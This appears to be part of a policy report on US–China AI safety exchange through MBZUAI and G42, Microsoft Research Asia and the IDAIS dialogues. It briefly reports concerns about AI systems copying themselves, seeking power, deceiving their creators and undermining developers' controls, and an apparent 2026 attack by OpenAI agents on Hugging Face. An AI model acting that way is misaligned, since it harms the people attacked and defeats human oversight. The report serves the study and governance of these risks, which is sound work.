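The most detailed account of MBZUAI's joint work with Chinese institutions comes from a critic, Yu (2024), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. *MBZUAI Partners With US Tech, Collaborates With PLA Scientists* (the PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces) lists 22 papers that MBZUAI researchers wrote with people at the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities under China's defence industry authority. All seven are on the American Entity List.

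Eight of the 22 papers also had a co-author at a European, North American or Australian institution. One, on how image models learn without labelled examples, was written by researchers at MBZUAI, Beihang University in Beijing, the University of California, Merced, and Google. Another had a co-author from Microsoft, though Yu does not say which country that person worked in. Elsewhere in the article, Yu describes two papers on wireless networks with co-authors from Chinese military institutions and the universities of Houston and Kent.

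Three-way papers exist, but nobody seems to have measured how common they are. Yu chose examples to show military links, and so left out papers written with ordinary universities such as Tsinghua. MBZUAI claims about 3,000 publications in leading journals and conferences, and sorting those by author affiliation would show how common three-way papers are. Judging by their titles, none of the 22 papers is about making AI itself safe.

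Yu also traces researchers who moved between Abu Dhabi and Chinese universities. Huang Lei of Beihang did part of his work on image models as a visiting scholar in Abu Dhabi. Guan Dayan spent 16 months at MBZUAI as a research scientist and now teaches at the Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the seven. Yu considers such visits a risk because the visitors may have used American chips that their home universities cannot legally buy, though anyone who wants a bridge between research systems would consider them a success.

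Yu calls this "plausible" but gives no example of it. The joint papers are much better documented, but their results are public, so they gave the Chinese armed forces little beyond what anyone could read. The transfer of unpublished know-how is a more reasonable worry, though a list of papers can't show whether it happened. Exovera, which has also reported on the university's staff and partners, raises a similar concern that the UAE could become a "pass through" between American researchers and sanctioned organisations in Russia and China.

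An article from the Jamestown Foundation claimed that the UAE set up MBZUAI in cooperation with China. In the university's later *Q&A with Eric Xing* (2024), Xing denies that it grew out of Chinese influence and describes it as "a neutral, safe platform for collaboration". He says that he has never dealt with the Chinese government or Chinese state companies over its policies, partnerships or sponsorship. The article also mentioned a Chinese award to Xing, which he described in *Letter to Peter Mattis Jamestown Foundation* (2024) as a one-time honour with no pay and no obligations.

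Xing warns that suspicion could harm useful partnerships and single people out for their ethnicity or where they studied. This is a fair objection to some of Yu's evidence, such as where people took their first degrees. Xing also calls his staff's Chinese contacts normal among leading academics and says the university strictly controls access to its facilities, but he does not discuss the seven military universities or explain who may use which machines. A published rule on visitors from Entity List institutions would answer Yu better than a general assurance.

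American universities have kept working with MBZUAI. It funds several joint projects a year with MIT, each led by one researcher from each university, and the teams may publish their findings openly, according to MIT News. Those terms fit the American exemption for fundamental research. They also let a Chinese professor in Abu Dhabi work with MIT without Chinese government funding, though MIT is among the American universities that must audit their ties with China.

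### Safety and trustworthy AI

Some of the new staff work on how far people can trust AI. Artem Shelmanov studies ways to detect when a language model is making things up. He worked on LM-Polygraph, an open framework for evaluating methods that estimate how uncertain a model is about its answer. One common method is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Divya Ramesh studies how people make decisions with AI and who is accountable for the results.

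Jaspal Singh's field, cryptography, could be more useful to rivals. He works on secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate something together without showing each other their data. In principle, it could support the secure evaluations that the Singapore Consensus calls for, but it remains very slow for large models, and Singh's profile does not mention testing AI.

None of the 24 profiles mentions dangerous abilities, loss of control or the testing of frontier models. About eleven are in biology and medicine, which suits a government that owns a large collection of Emirati genetic data. MBZUAI has the people and computers for Chinese and Western scientists to do safety research together, but its recent hiring does not suggest this is a priority.

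### K2 Think

In September 2025 MBZUAI and G42, the UAE's leading AI company, released K2 Think, a model that reasons through problems before it answers. It used a Chinese model and American chips.

In *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had published. They chose it partly because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, which made it easier to see what their own training added.

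They first trained it on worked solutions, an approach they took from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted some 92,000 problems with checkable answers and received a reward for each correct answer. Most of the improvement came from the worked solutions, which raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition to about 79 per cent, while reinforcement learning improved it by only about 5 per cent more.

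When the finished system answers a question, a separate model writes a short plan, K2 Think produces three answers, and another model compares them and keeps the best. Cheng and colleagues report that the system matches or beats much larger models at mathematics. They made this comparison themselves, and it slightly favors K2 Think because it counts only the 32-billion-parameter model, not the other models used to produce the answer.

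The public version ran on chips from Cerebras, an American company that makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer. The chip's own memory held the entire model, which let the model produce about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, ten times the usual speed. A long proof of 32,000 tokens took 16 seconds instead of nearly three minutes.

Alibaba and Cerebras did not have to deal with each other for this to happen. Alibaba provided a free download that nobody can take back, while Cerebras provided hardware, which Washington can restrict at any time. A university that combines the two in this way therefore depends on continued American consent but hardly on Chinese consent.

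It also means that K2 Think combined Chinese and American products without bringing Chinese and American researchers together. Its weights and code are public, so teams in either country can test it separately. The next such model may be politically riskier. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, was among the companies accused of copying in the American accusations of September 2026, and this gives a laboratory that relies on American chips a reason to start from a model other than Qwen.

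### How G42 chose the American side

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The company's chief executive, Peng Xiao, is a trustee of MBZUAI. Someone from G42 also attended Singapore's 2026 exchange. G42 has already faced most of the kinds of American pressure that the university could face in the future.

G42 once held stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance and used Chinese suppliers. In November 2023 the New York Times reported on G42's links to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company under American sanctions. Within weeks Xiao announced a break with Chinese suppliers and told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides" (Lim 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). In January 2024 a US House committee criticised G42's Chinese connections.

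G42 seems to have cut its ties with China more completely in equipment than in investment. It gave up its Chinese holdings, but according to Masa Rick they went to Lunate, another investment firm in Tahnoon's business empire. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this more a reorganisation than a true divestment.

In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. Microsoft (2024) said the deal was backed by a binding security agreement, drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed the investment because it pushed Huawei out.

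In December 2024, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the US government had licensed advanced chips for a Microsoft facility in the UAE, on the condition that Microsoft keep out personnel from countries under American arms embargoes and anyone on the Entity List. According to The Edge Malaysia, the restrictions covered people physically in China, the Chinese government, and staff of any organisation with headquarters in China.

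The United States and the UAE signed a wider technology agreement in May 2025. They also planned a joint data-centre campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts, including a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI. The US government approved the sale of advanced AI chips to G42 that November, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025).

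The largest change came on 10 July 2026, when the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allowed UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and they must apply to keep it unless they "become U.S. companies" by then.

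Nobody outside the government seems to know what this means. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reported that export lawyers had never seen such a condition and could not say whether registering in an American state would satisfy it. Emirati officials had indicated that American investors would own most of the company, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. In November G42 said only that it already had substantial American ties and would follow the rules. American ownership would damage one of its main products, computing that foreign governments can use outside the reach of American law.

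The arrangement has opponents in Washington too. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that earlier administrations held back because they feared technology would leak to China. Democrats object that Tahnoon and others agreed to invest $500 million in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company days before Trump's second inauguration. The White House denies any conflict of interest. But a later president could easily decide to review the whole arrangement, which makes it too uncertain a basis for planning a ten-year laboratory.

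### Whether the conditions reach the university

The July rule does not mention MBZUAI. It approves government agencies but excludes state-owned corporations and anyone who works for the government on a contract or grant. MBZUAI, which the state founded and funds, looks more like a grantee than a ministry, though only American officials could decide whether the rule approves it.

If MBZUAI does not count as an agency, it needs a licence to take delivery of new advanced chips, or it can ask to join the approved list. The Commerce Secretary is supposed to decide such requests within 30 days. Buying through G42 would not solve the problem. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the final recipient and every end user must have approval. Renting time on G42's machines might avoid the need for approval, since a customer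 who only logs in does not receive a chip, but it would be safer for the university to ask first.

The 2024 licence's conditions on people apply to Microsoft's facility, not the campus. It is unclear how they would apply to a Chinese citizen on MBZUAI's staff, who works for an Emirati employer and lives in Abu Dhabi but comes from a country under an American arms embargo. They would clearly bar a Tsinghua professor on sabbatical, who is employed by a Chinese organisation.

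MBZUAI appears to have more freedom with its own machines. Xing says the university bought its chips legally and that its researchers and students have about the same access to them as foreign students have at American universities. No public American condition governs whom the university hires or invites, although the deemed-reexport rule still limits what it may show them.

Less formal pressure may matter more. Xiao, who said that his company could not work with both sides, helps oversee a university whose purpose includes working with both. If G42 commits to American partners and MBZUAI depends on it for computing, the trustees may start to wonder whether hosting a visitor from Beihang is worth the risk of objections from US officials. There is no sign yet that they have told anyone to stop inviting such visitors.

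### War in the region

American and Israeli strikes on Iran began in February 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE carried out dozens of air strikes of its own and intercepted hundreds of missiles, Hindustan Times reported. The fighting gave researchers with offers from Abu Dhabi good reason to reconsider.

Few students seem to have left. MBZUAI had 653 at the start of February. About 140 of them graduated in May, at a ceremony described in Zawya's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed attends Mohamed bin Zayed University* (2026), and just over 400 new students arrived in August. If everyone else stayed, the total would be a little over 900, about what the university reported. The figures are rounded, so some departures might not show up in them. Many of the new students had probably applied before the fighting began, so the class of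 2027 will be a better test.

The effect on conferences is harder to trace. MBZUAI's announcements do not mention the war, and its fifth-anniversary events took place too early in the year to provide much evidence. Organisers who chose another city would have had no reason to announce it.

The war has also made the UAE look less neutral. The July rule, partly a reward for the UAE's help against Iran, placed it among Washington's closest partners in export control. Xing can still promise Chinese and American researchers equal treatment on campus, but a Chinese official deciding whether to approve a colleague's trip to Abu Dhabi now has to consider that the UAE recently fought alongside the United States.

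## Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as a bridge for researchers

MBZUAI hires Chinese and Western researchers to work in a third country. Microsoft had already brought such researchers together in China, at the laboratory it set up in Beijing in 1998, now called Microsoft Research Asia. The laboratory is not strictly an intermediary venue, because it belongs to an American company and has been based in Beijing for most of its history. But it kept Chinese and American researchers in regular contact for more than two decades without either government organising it, and two of its early staff later contributed to the Singapore Consensus.

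### How the laboratory worked

The laboratory had five employees when Microsoft (1998) announced it, and the company planned to have 100 there within a few years. Its first head was Kai-Fu Lee, a specialist in speech recognition who much later became a trustee of MBZUAI. By October 2001 Zhang Yaqin was leading about 100 researchers there, according to Microsoft (2001). On the laboratory's tenth anniversary Microsoft counted 350 full-time employees and about as many interns.

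A company can run this kind of exchange mostly through ordinary business, such as paying salaries, giving staff access to its code and moving them between offices. Microsoft wanted good researchers and new technology for its products, so it did not have to persuade anyone in Washington that contact with China was worthwhile in itself. Chinese officials wanted their students to learn from foreign experts. By January 2016 the education ministry had given the company an award for cooperation ten years running, according to Microsoft's timeline of its work in China.

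Interns from Chinese universities spent months on a project with a Microsoft researcher and could publish the results. Students in the joint doctoral programmes earned their degrees from a Chinese university but did much of their research at the laboratory, under a second supervisor there. By late 2019 the laboratory ran ten joint laboratories with Chinese universities, including Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang, according to ITHome's *微软老兵的23年，沈向洋留下了什么？* (2019).

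Some of these relationships were between one student and one supervisor. The Chinese technology site Leiphone names three people who called the researcher Zhang Lei their mentor, including Colin Huang, who later founded the shopping company Pinduoduo.

Staff also moved between Beijing and Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle. Harry Shum, who now chairs the board of Hong Kong's new AI institute, joined Microsoft in Redmond in 1996, helped found the Beijing laboratory two years later and became its third head in 2004. He then ran product development for the search engine Bing and, from 2013, all of Microsoft's research. Lidong Zhou earned a doctorate at Cornell and worked for Microsoft in Silicon Valley and Redmond before taking over the Beijing laboratory in 2021, according to Microsoft Research.

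The laboratory published its best-known result, the deep residual network, in 2015. Researchers had found that adding more layers to a neural network made it harder to train and eventually less accurate. Residual networks solved this with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it unchanged, so the layer only has to learn a correction.

He Kaiming, Zhang Xiangyu, Ren Shaoqing and Sun Jian wrote the paper. Zhang and Ren were doctoral students from Chinese universities. He Kaiming later moved to Facebook and then MIT, while Sun became chief scientist of Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company. American and Chinese companies still use the same kind of shortcut in the language models they build today.

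### Where its people went

ITHome reported that by 2019 the laboratory had nearly 7,000 alumni working in research and industry. Most had presumably been interns, since a laboratory with a few hundred employees could not have lost that many in 21 years. More than 15 were chief executives or chief technology officers of internet companies, including almost all of China's leading ones. Wang Jian, an early recruit, later built Alibaba's cloud business. Other alumni hold senior posts at SenseTime and DeepSeek, according to an August 2026 Reuters report that The Standard published as *Microsoft retreats in China*.

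These figures show how far the laboratory's influence reached but not how much any one person learned there, since a student who spent three months in Beijing counts the same as somebody who stayed for 20 years.

Zhou Ming, one of those who stayed, came from Tsinghua in 1999 hoping to build a leading research group on human language and help raise Chinese and Asian work in the field to the highest level. When he left in 2020, he felt he had done both, according to Synced's *Zhou Ming, Assistant Director of Microsoft Research Asia NLP Resigns* (2020). His group had supplied Bing with tools for spelling, sentence analysis and answering questions. Synced also credits it with several chatbots, including Tay, which Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after users got it to post racist messages.

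### From the laboratory to the Singapore Consensus

Two of the laboratory's first recruits now work on AI safety with Western scientists. Zhang Yaqin, its former head, has helped plan both Singapore exchanges. Zhang Hongjiang contributed to the 2025 Consensus and spoke on the FutureChina panel about the need for communication between rivals.

Zhang Yaqin already knew the work of several other planners well. He, Yoshua Bengio, Dawn Song and Xue Lan helped write *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, and a year later all four were on the planning committee in Singapore. A Chinese scientist who has run an American company's laboratory knows how such a company makes decisions. His Western colleagues have also had many years to judge whether he keeps his word, and a government can hardly create that kind of trust in time for a conference.

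It is less clear how much of the trust came from Microsoft. Both Zhangs had earned doctorates in the West and worked in American laboratories before 1998, so Microsoft may have hired people who were already good at working in both countries. Both have also held important posts since then. Zhang Yaqin was president of Baidu and now runs an AI institute at Tsinghua, which would be reason enough to invite him to Singapore.

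Two people out of nearly 7,000 are also weak evidence that working together makes researchers care about safety. Most of the alumni with well-known careers went into companies that build AI products, where they have strong reasons to compete with Microsoft.

### Measuring a model's values

The laboratory has done some safety research of its own. In October 2022 it held a workshop for experts in computer science, psychology, sociology and law. According to Microsoft Research's *Societal AI*, the workshop led to a project called Value Compass. It later led to a white paper, which Microsoft Research describes as setting out ten research questions about AI and society.

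Value Compass is meant to identify which values a language model acts on. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) based *Value FULCRA* on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They collected 2,500 provocative questions, including one about the price of a hitman, and two answers to each from open models. They then scored each answer against 58 more specific values, giving +1 if it supported the value, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it had no clear connection. These scores can be combined into one number for each basic value.

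GPT-4 judged each answer five times, with the instructions worded differently each time, and the majority decided. Where the five judgements disagreed too much, three people with master's degrees in psychology corrected the result. The models' answers supported achievement, which here meant completing the task, even more than social values such as security and benevolence. That is a little worrying when the task is harmful, such as working out the price of a hitman, though developers already knew that being helpful can conflict with being harmless.

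The study is also a good example of exchange through published work, because it drew on three organisations that did not have to negotiate with each other. The questions came from red teaming by Anthropic, the answers from a dataset by researchers at Peking University, and most of the labels from an OpenAI model.

*Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a website that compares 33 models by scoring them on 27 dimensions: Schwartz's ten values, five foundations of human morality, six traits that researchers had identified in language models, and six types of safety risk. Users can choose how much weight each dimension gets and compare a model's values with survey results from countries such as Britain, China and the United States.

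The website generates its own test questions, because a model may have seen published ones in training. Its question generator tries to maximise

(1 − α)D + αI

where D is how much the models differ in the values their answers express, I is how strongly a question brings out values at all, and α sets the balance between the two. Without I, the generator might pick a science question that has nothing to do with values. With I alone, it would favour questions that made every answer express every value, and the models would look the same. Another system reads the answers and identifies the values in them. A model's score for a value is its average over many questions and answers.

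The generator comes from *Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2024), which builds on adaptive exams, where each answer determines the next question. A question is most informative when the candidate has an even chance of getting it right. A test that every model passes is therefore of little use, and the usual tests of values were nearly that easy. Llama-2-70B-Chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo both did implausibly well at judging moral statements and filling in questionnaires, but much worse when the researchers examined their responses to realistic situations.

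The generated questions also revealed differences between Chinese and American models that a fixed test had missed. One question compared creative, hands-on teaching with traditional lessons. OpenAI's o3-mini preferred the hands-on approach, which fits the values of self-direction and stimulation, while DeepSeek-R1 preferred structured lessons, which fit conformity.

The generator looks for questions on which models disagree, so the gap it finds may be larger than the gap in everyday use. The teaching example is a single prompt, and it matches a common stereotype of the two countries. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that they have reliable data on only a few cultures.

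As a collaboration, the 2025 paper is close to what the Singapore organisers want. Five of its 14 authors worked at Microsoft Research Asia, six at Fudan, Tsinghua and Renmin universities, and three at the University of Chicago and William & Mary, a university in Virginia. One of those three, Jindong Wang, had worked at the laboratory before moving to the United States. The subject was relatively safe to share, since a test of whether a model values tradition reveals nothing about weapons. But for the same reason, the test does not help with the dangerous abilities that most worry the two governments.

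### Microsoft pulls back

American politicians began to criticise the laboratory's Chinese partners in 2019. In April the Financial Times reported that its researchers had written AI papers with people at the military-run National University of Defense Technology. Senator Marco Rubio and others said that the work could help the Chinese government watch its own people. Microsoft answered that the research was fundamental, openly published and legal in both countries.

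Microsoft later restricted what the laboratory could do. In 2023 Brad Smith, the company's president, told American lawmakers that Microsoft did no research in China on quantum computing and other sensitive technologies. By early 2024 the company had also stopped the laboratory from hiring or working with students from universities linked to the Chinese military, according to The New York Times. That rule would exclude interns from some of China's best engineering schools, including the Harbin Institute of Technology, with which the laboratory had run one of its joint laboratories.

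American export controls caused a different problem. Microsoft's engineers in China could no longer use some of the most advanced chips and AI models, Reuters reported, even though the company sold access to such models elsewhere. Researchers in Beijing might therefore be unable to experiment on frontier models that they could still read about.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Smith had debated the laboratory's future for at least a year, according to *Microsoft Debates What to Do With AI Lab in China*, a New York Times report reprinted by Financial Express. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research, told the New York Times that nobody had discussed closing the laboratory. But two people told Reuters that Microsoft had considered closing it and decided to relocate some of the best researchers instead.

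The first new site was in Vancouver. In June 2023 Microsoft was applying for visas to move researchers there from Beijing, according to TechNode's *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* (2023). Asia Business Daily's *"Stop Brain Drain" MS Withdraws AI Research Center in China* wrongly described this as the relocation of the whole laboratory, but was probably right that Microsoft feared losing its best people to Chinese companies. Sites followed in Tokyo in 2024 and Singapore in 2025.

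In May 2024 Microsoft offered many of its other Chinese staff the chance to move abroad. TrendForce, citing The Wall Street Journal, puts the number at 700 to 800 people in cloud computing and machine learning, while Reuters later reported 1,000 top engineers. They worked in several parts of the company, and only some can have been at Microsoft Research Asia. About a third accepted, according to Reuters' sources. Many senior engineers instead went to Chinese universities and companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families.

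Some of the laboratory's leading researchers moved to Chinese institutions. MGR Online, a Thai news site relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that Liu Tieyan, a vice-president of the laboratory, left in 2024 and became the founding head and Communist Party secretary of a new academy in Beijing. In June 2025 Microsoft laid off its AI for science team, which Liu had once led. A month later Cao Ting, who worked on running large models on small devices, joined Zhang Yaqin's institute at Tsinghua. The laboratory's old network may have helped her find the post, but this time it connected two people in Beijing.

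Moving researchers out of China weakens the laboratory's role as a bridge, even if they stay at Microsoft. A researcher in Vancouver can use the best models but no longer sees Tsinghua students every day. One who stays in Beijing and joins a university keeps that contact but loses their American colleagues.

### The laboratory in 2026

Microsoft Research Asia is still open. In September 2026 its *About us* page listed laboratories and staff in Beijing, Shanghai, Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong. Microsoft closed a separate Shanghai laboratory in 2025, which had helped local companies to develop products, as Silicon UK's *Microsoft Shutters Shanghai Lab In Latest China Pullback* reported. Microsoft told Reuters that it remained committed to the Chinese market, and one source said it had no current plans to leave.

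The laboratory's leader is harder to identify. The same page listed Samir Mittal, a vice-president of research and development, as its leader, while Zhou's profile still listed him as managing director. On 28 September Microsoft appointed Zhang Qi as chairman of its wider research and development group in the region, after Wang Yongdong retired.

Microsoft's reasons for staying in China have changed. The country brought in only 1.5 per cent of the company's revenue in 2024, and the most promising business there is now helping Chinese companies such as ByteDance to operate abroad. Access to Chinese engineers remains a reason to stay, according to Reuters. If either that business or access to engineers became less valuable, Microsoft could close the laboratory without consulting anyone who relies on it for contact with the other side. The company has reorganised research quickly elsewhere.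 In 2026 it moved a group called AI Frontiers out of Microsoft Research, and the group's leader, John Langford, resigned because he thought his new managers had little interest in research, according to Mint's *Who is John Langford?*.

The Singapore site could be the most useful for safety research. Chinese and American employees can work there with fewer restrictions on models than in Beijing, and they are already in the city where the exchanges take place. Microsoft was still recruiting researchers for the site in November 2025, and nothing in its announcements suggests it chose Singapore with AI safety in mind.

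### Who gained more

Critics say that Microsoft trained the industry that now competes with America's, and the careers of the lab's alumni support this claim. The US government put SenseTime and Megvii on the Entity List in October 2019 for their part in the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Megvii's chief scientist at the time was an alumnus who had co-invented the residual network. In September 2026 American agencies accused DeepSeek, where other alumni work, of copying American models. Microsoft itself has published an employee's remark that the alumni network was among its "greatest contributions to Chinese R&D".

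Defenders can point to what Microsoft got in return. The laboratory contributed to Windows, Office, Azure, Xbox and several other products, according to Microsoft's *Growing a generation of computer scientists*. ITHome also credits it with the methods HoloLens headsets used to build three-dimensional models and with some of the algorithms that assign work to Azure's machines. Microsoft also got Shum, who improved its search engine and then ran its research worldwide. By its own account, Microsoft invested more than $1 billion in research and development in China over a decade, a figure that also covers its other Chinese research groups.

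Open science also benefited, and here the defenders have the better case. American companies could use the residual network as soon as the paper appeared, and they did. The critics have a stronger argument about people, because an experienced engineer, unlike a published method, is available to only one employer at a time. Most of those engineers stayed in China, and about two-thirds declined when Microsoft offered to move them in 2024.

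Neither side knows what would have happened without the laboratory. Some of its interns might have gone to American universities and settled there, which would have been better for the United States. Others would probably have joined Chinese companies sooner, without having worked with an American.

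## Geneva, Shanghai and dialogues that change location

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, have no permanent venue. The organisers have held them near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and can try another country if meeting in one becomes difficult. Researchers who met through Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, by contrast, depended on one company's willingness to keep it open.

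### Who runs the dialogues

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked with them on it and then founded the Safe AI Forum, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum now runs the series. It began as a project inside FAR.AI, Adam Gleave's non-profit, and has since become an independent American charity with Gleave on its board, as *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) explains.

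The known donors are American. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records one-year grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* also lists a grant for operating expenses from Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropy. Local partners help with each meeting. In Shanghai they were Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab.

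The organisers do not seem to have published any rule for choosing participants. Judging by who signs the joint statements, they rely heavily on people they already know. Six people signed all four statements between 2023 and 2025: Bengio, Russell, Yao, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two of the organisers, Heide and Gleave. People who attend regularly can speak more frankly to each other, but sceptics are probably as rare as they are in Singapore.

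The same people also helped create the Singapore exchange. Six of the eight academics who planned the 2025 meeting there had already signed at least one IDAIS statement. Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at IMDA, signed in Venice seven months before her agency hosted its own meeting.

### Meetings in Europe and in China

The table counts the signatories in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* by affiliation. It includes Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, among the Chinese signatories.

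| Meeting | Signatories | From mainland China | From Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | 4 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | 1 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | 2 |

Mainland Chinese signatories made up half the total at the meetings in China and 30 per cent at those in Europe. The difference among company staff is larger. Zhang Peng, who runs the AI developer Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, both signed in Beijing. Two people from CAICT, the industry ministry's research body, signed in Shanghai. Western scientists were still willing to travel to China, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in both Venice and Shanghai. These lists are only a rough guide to attendance, since Zhang Yaqin took part in Venice but is not among the signatories.

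The location also affects who hears the results. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, though this did not require them to promise anything. In Venice, the scientists presented their statement to policymakers and to Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. None of the meetings has taken place in the United States, so the scientists have not had a comparable audience in Washington.

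### What the scientists asked for

At Oxford the scientists described AI safety as a global public good and asked governments to start coordinating internationally. They also wanted developers to register their most advanced systems and spend roughly a third of their research budgets on safety.

In Beijing they proposed "red lines", things that no AI system should do. A system should not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", as quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. It also should not seek power, deceive its creators, carry out cyberattacks or help anyone build weapons of mass destruction.

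The Venice meeting dealt with how to enforce these limits. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the Beijing red lines. An international body would coordinate the rules, and countries could refuse market access to those who broke them, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists also wanted more research on verification.

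By the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists thought that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their developers' controls. This was a stronger warning than the Singapore Consensus had given two months earlier. The scientists asked for mandatory safety tests, red lines that outsiders could check, and systems designed to be safe from the start.

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum organised it with Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The scientists focused on criminals, terrorists and other people outside government who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The full text of the declaration, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026),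 includes a forecast that such people, even with very limited means, would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year.

The subject suits rivals because neither government has to accept blame for the threat. Most of the London proposals also let each country act separately, by building its own capacity to test models for dangerous abilities and strengthening its own power grids and hospitals. Governments and developers would agree on the levels of cyber ability at which a model must be tested before release, and its release might be delayed. The scientists wanted these levels in a "legal compact" because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. That could be a problem for Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, since they cannot withdraw a model later.

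Three months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The scientists in London had been right that AI cyberattacks were close, but they had treated loss of control mainly as a later danger, and this attack came from a leading company's own systems.

The English text of the London statement gives the stakes as "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation gives them as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The discrepancy is probably a translation mistake, but it is awkward in a document meant to show that both sides agree.

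The statements do not suggest that scientists were more cautious in China, since the Beijing text contains some of the firmest prohibitions in the series. At the European meetings, the scientists paid more attention to what states should do, and the appeal to governments became more direct over time. They addressed "leading AI nations" at Oxford and named the United States and China in London. Five statements are too few to show that location caused these differences, especially as AI changed so much between them.

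### A dialogue without a laboratory

IDAIS does not depend on a single host, but it has no laboratory or secure income of its own. The Safe AI Forum employs a few researchers, including Saad Siddiqui, who helped write the 2025 paper on what rivals can safely share. The forum's staff also supervise trainees on incident reporting and verification, according to MATS's *Safe AI Forum*. But finding out whether a new model can copy itself requires building a test and getting access to the model. The dialogue can recommend this work, but nobody at the participants' own institutions is obliged to do it.

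The organisers wanted the first meeting to "inform intergovernmental processes", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They never presented the dialogue as a substitute for a laboratory. The aim of informing governments implies a reasonable defence of small private meetings, where scientists can agree on things that governments are not yet ready to say. A professor who calls for a ban on self-copying AI does not bind anyone, and officials can see how others react before they adopt or ignore the idea.

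Governments later took up some of the same subjects. The Venice scientists asked for incident reporting in September 2024, two years before Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's call in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control". The scientists may have helped make such language acceptable, since they had taken their statements to Chinese officials, but officials had many other sources of advice.

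### What Geneva offers

Geneva combines Swiss neutrality with permanent institutions. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, is based there, and both the United States and China have UN missions in the city. Officials can therefore discuss AI there as part of ordinary UN business. Private groups also use the city. Globethics, a Geneva-based ethics organisation, published *Harnessing the Power of AI* (2026), a report on a Track 2 safety dialogue.

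None of this guarantees agreement, as the 2024 US–China talks in Geneva showed. Geneva also cannot make governments send senior people.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes it as the first meeting of all UN members devoted to the subject. The United States took part only at working level. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The seniority of China's delegation is less clear.

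The other participants also had mixed priorities. In more than 1,500 written submissions sent beforehand, governments ranked "capacity-building" first, which mainly means helping poorer countries develop and use AI, while most other groups put safety first. A safety researcher in Geneva meets officials from countries that Singapore's exchange does not reach, but many of those officials have more pressing concerns than frontier models.

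Bengio presented the first report of a new UN scientific panel, which he chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The 40-member panel makes no policy recommendations, because the chairs thought these would politicise its evidence. IDAIS does recommend policy, so Bengio can present findings to governments through the panel and argue for red lines through the dialogue.

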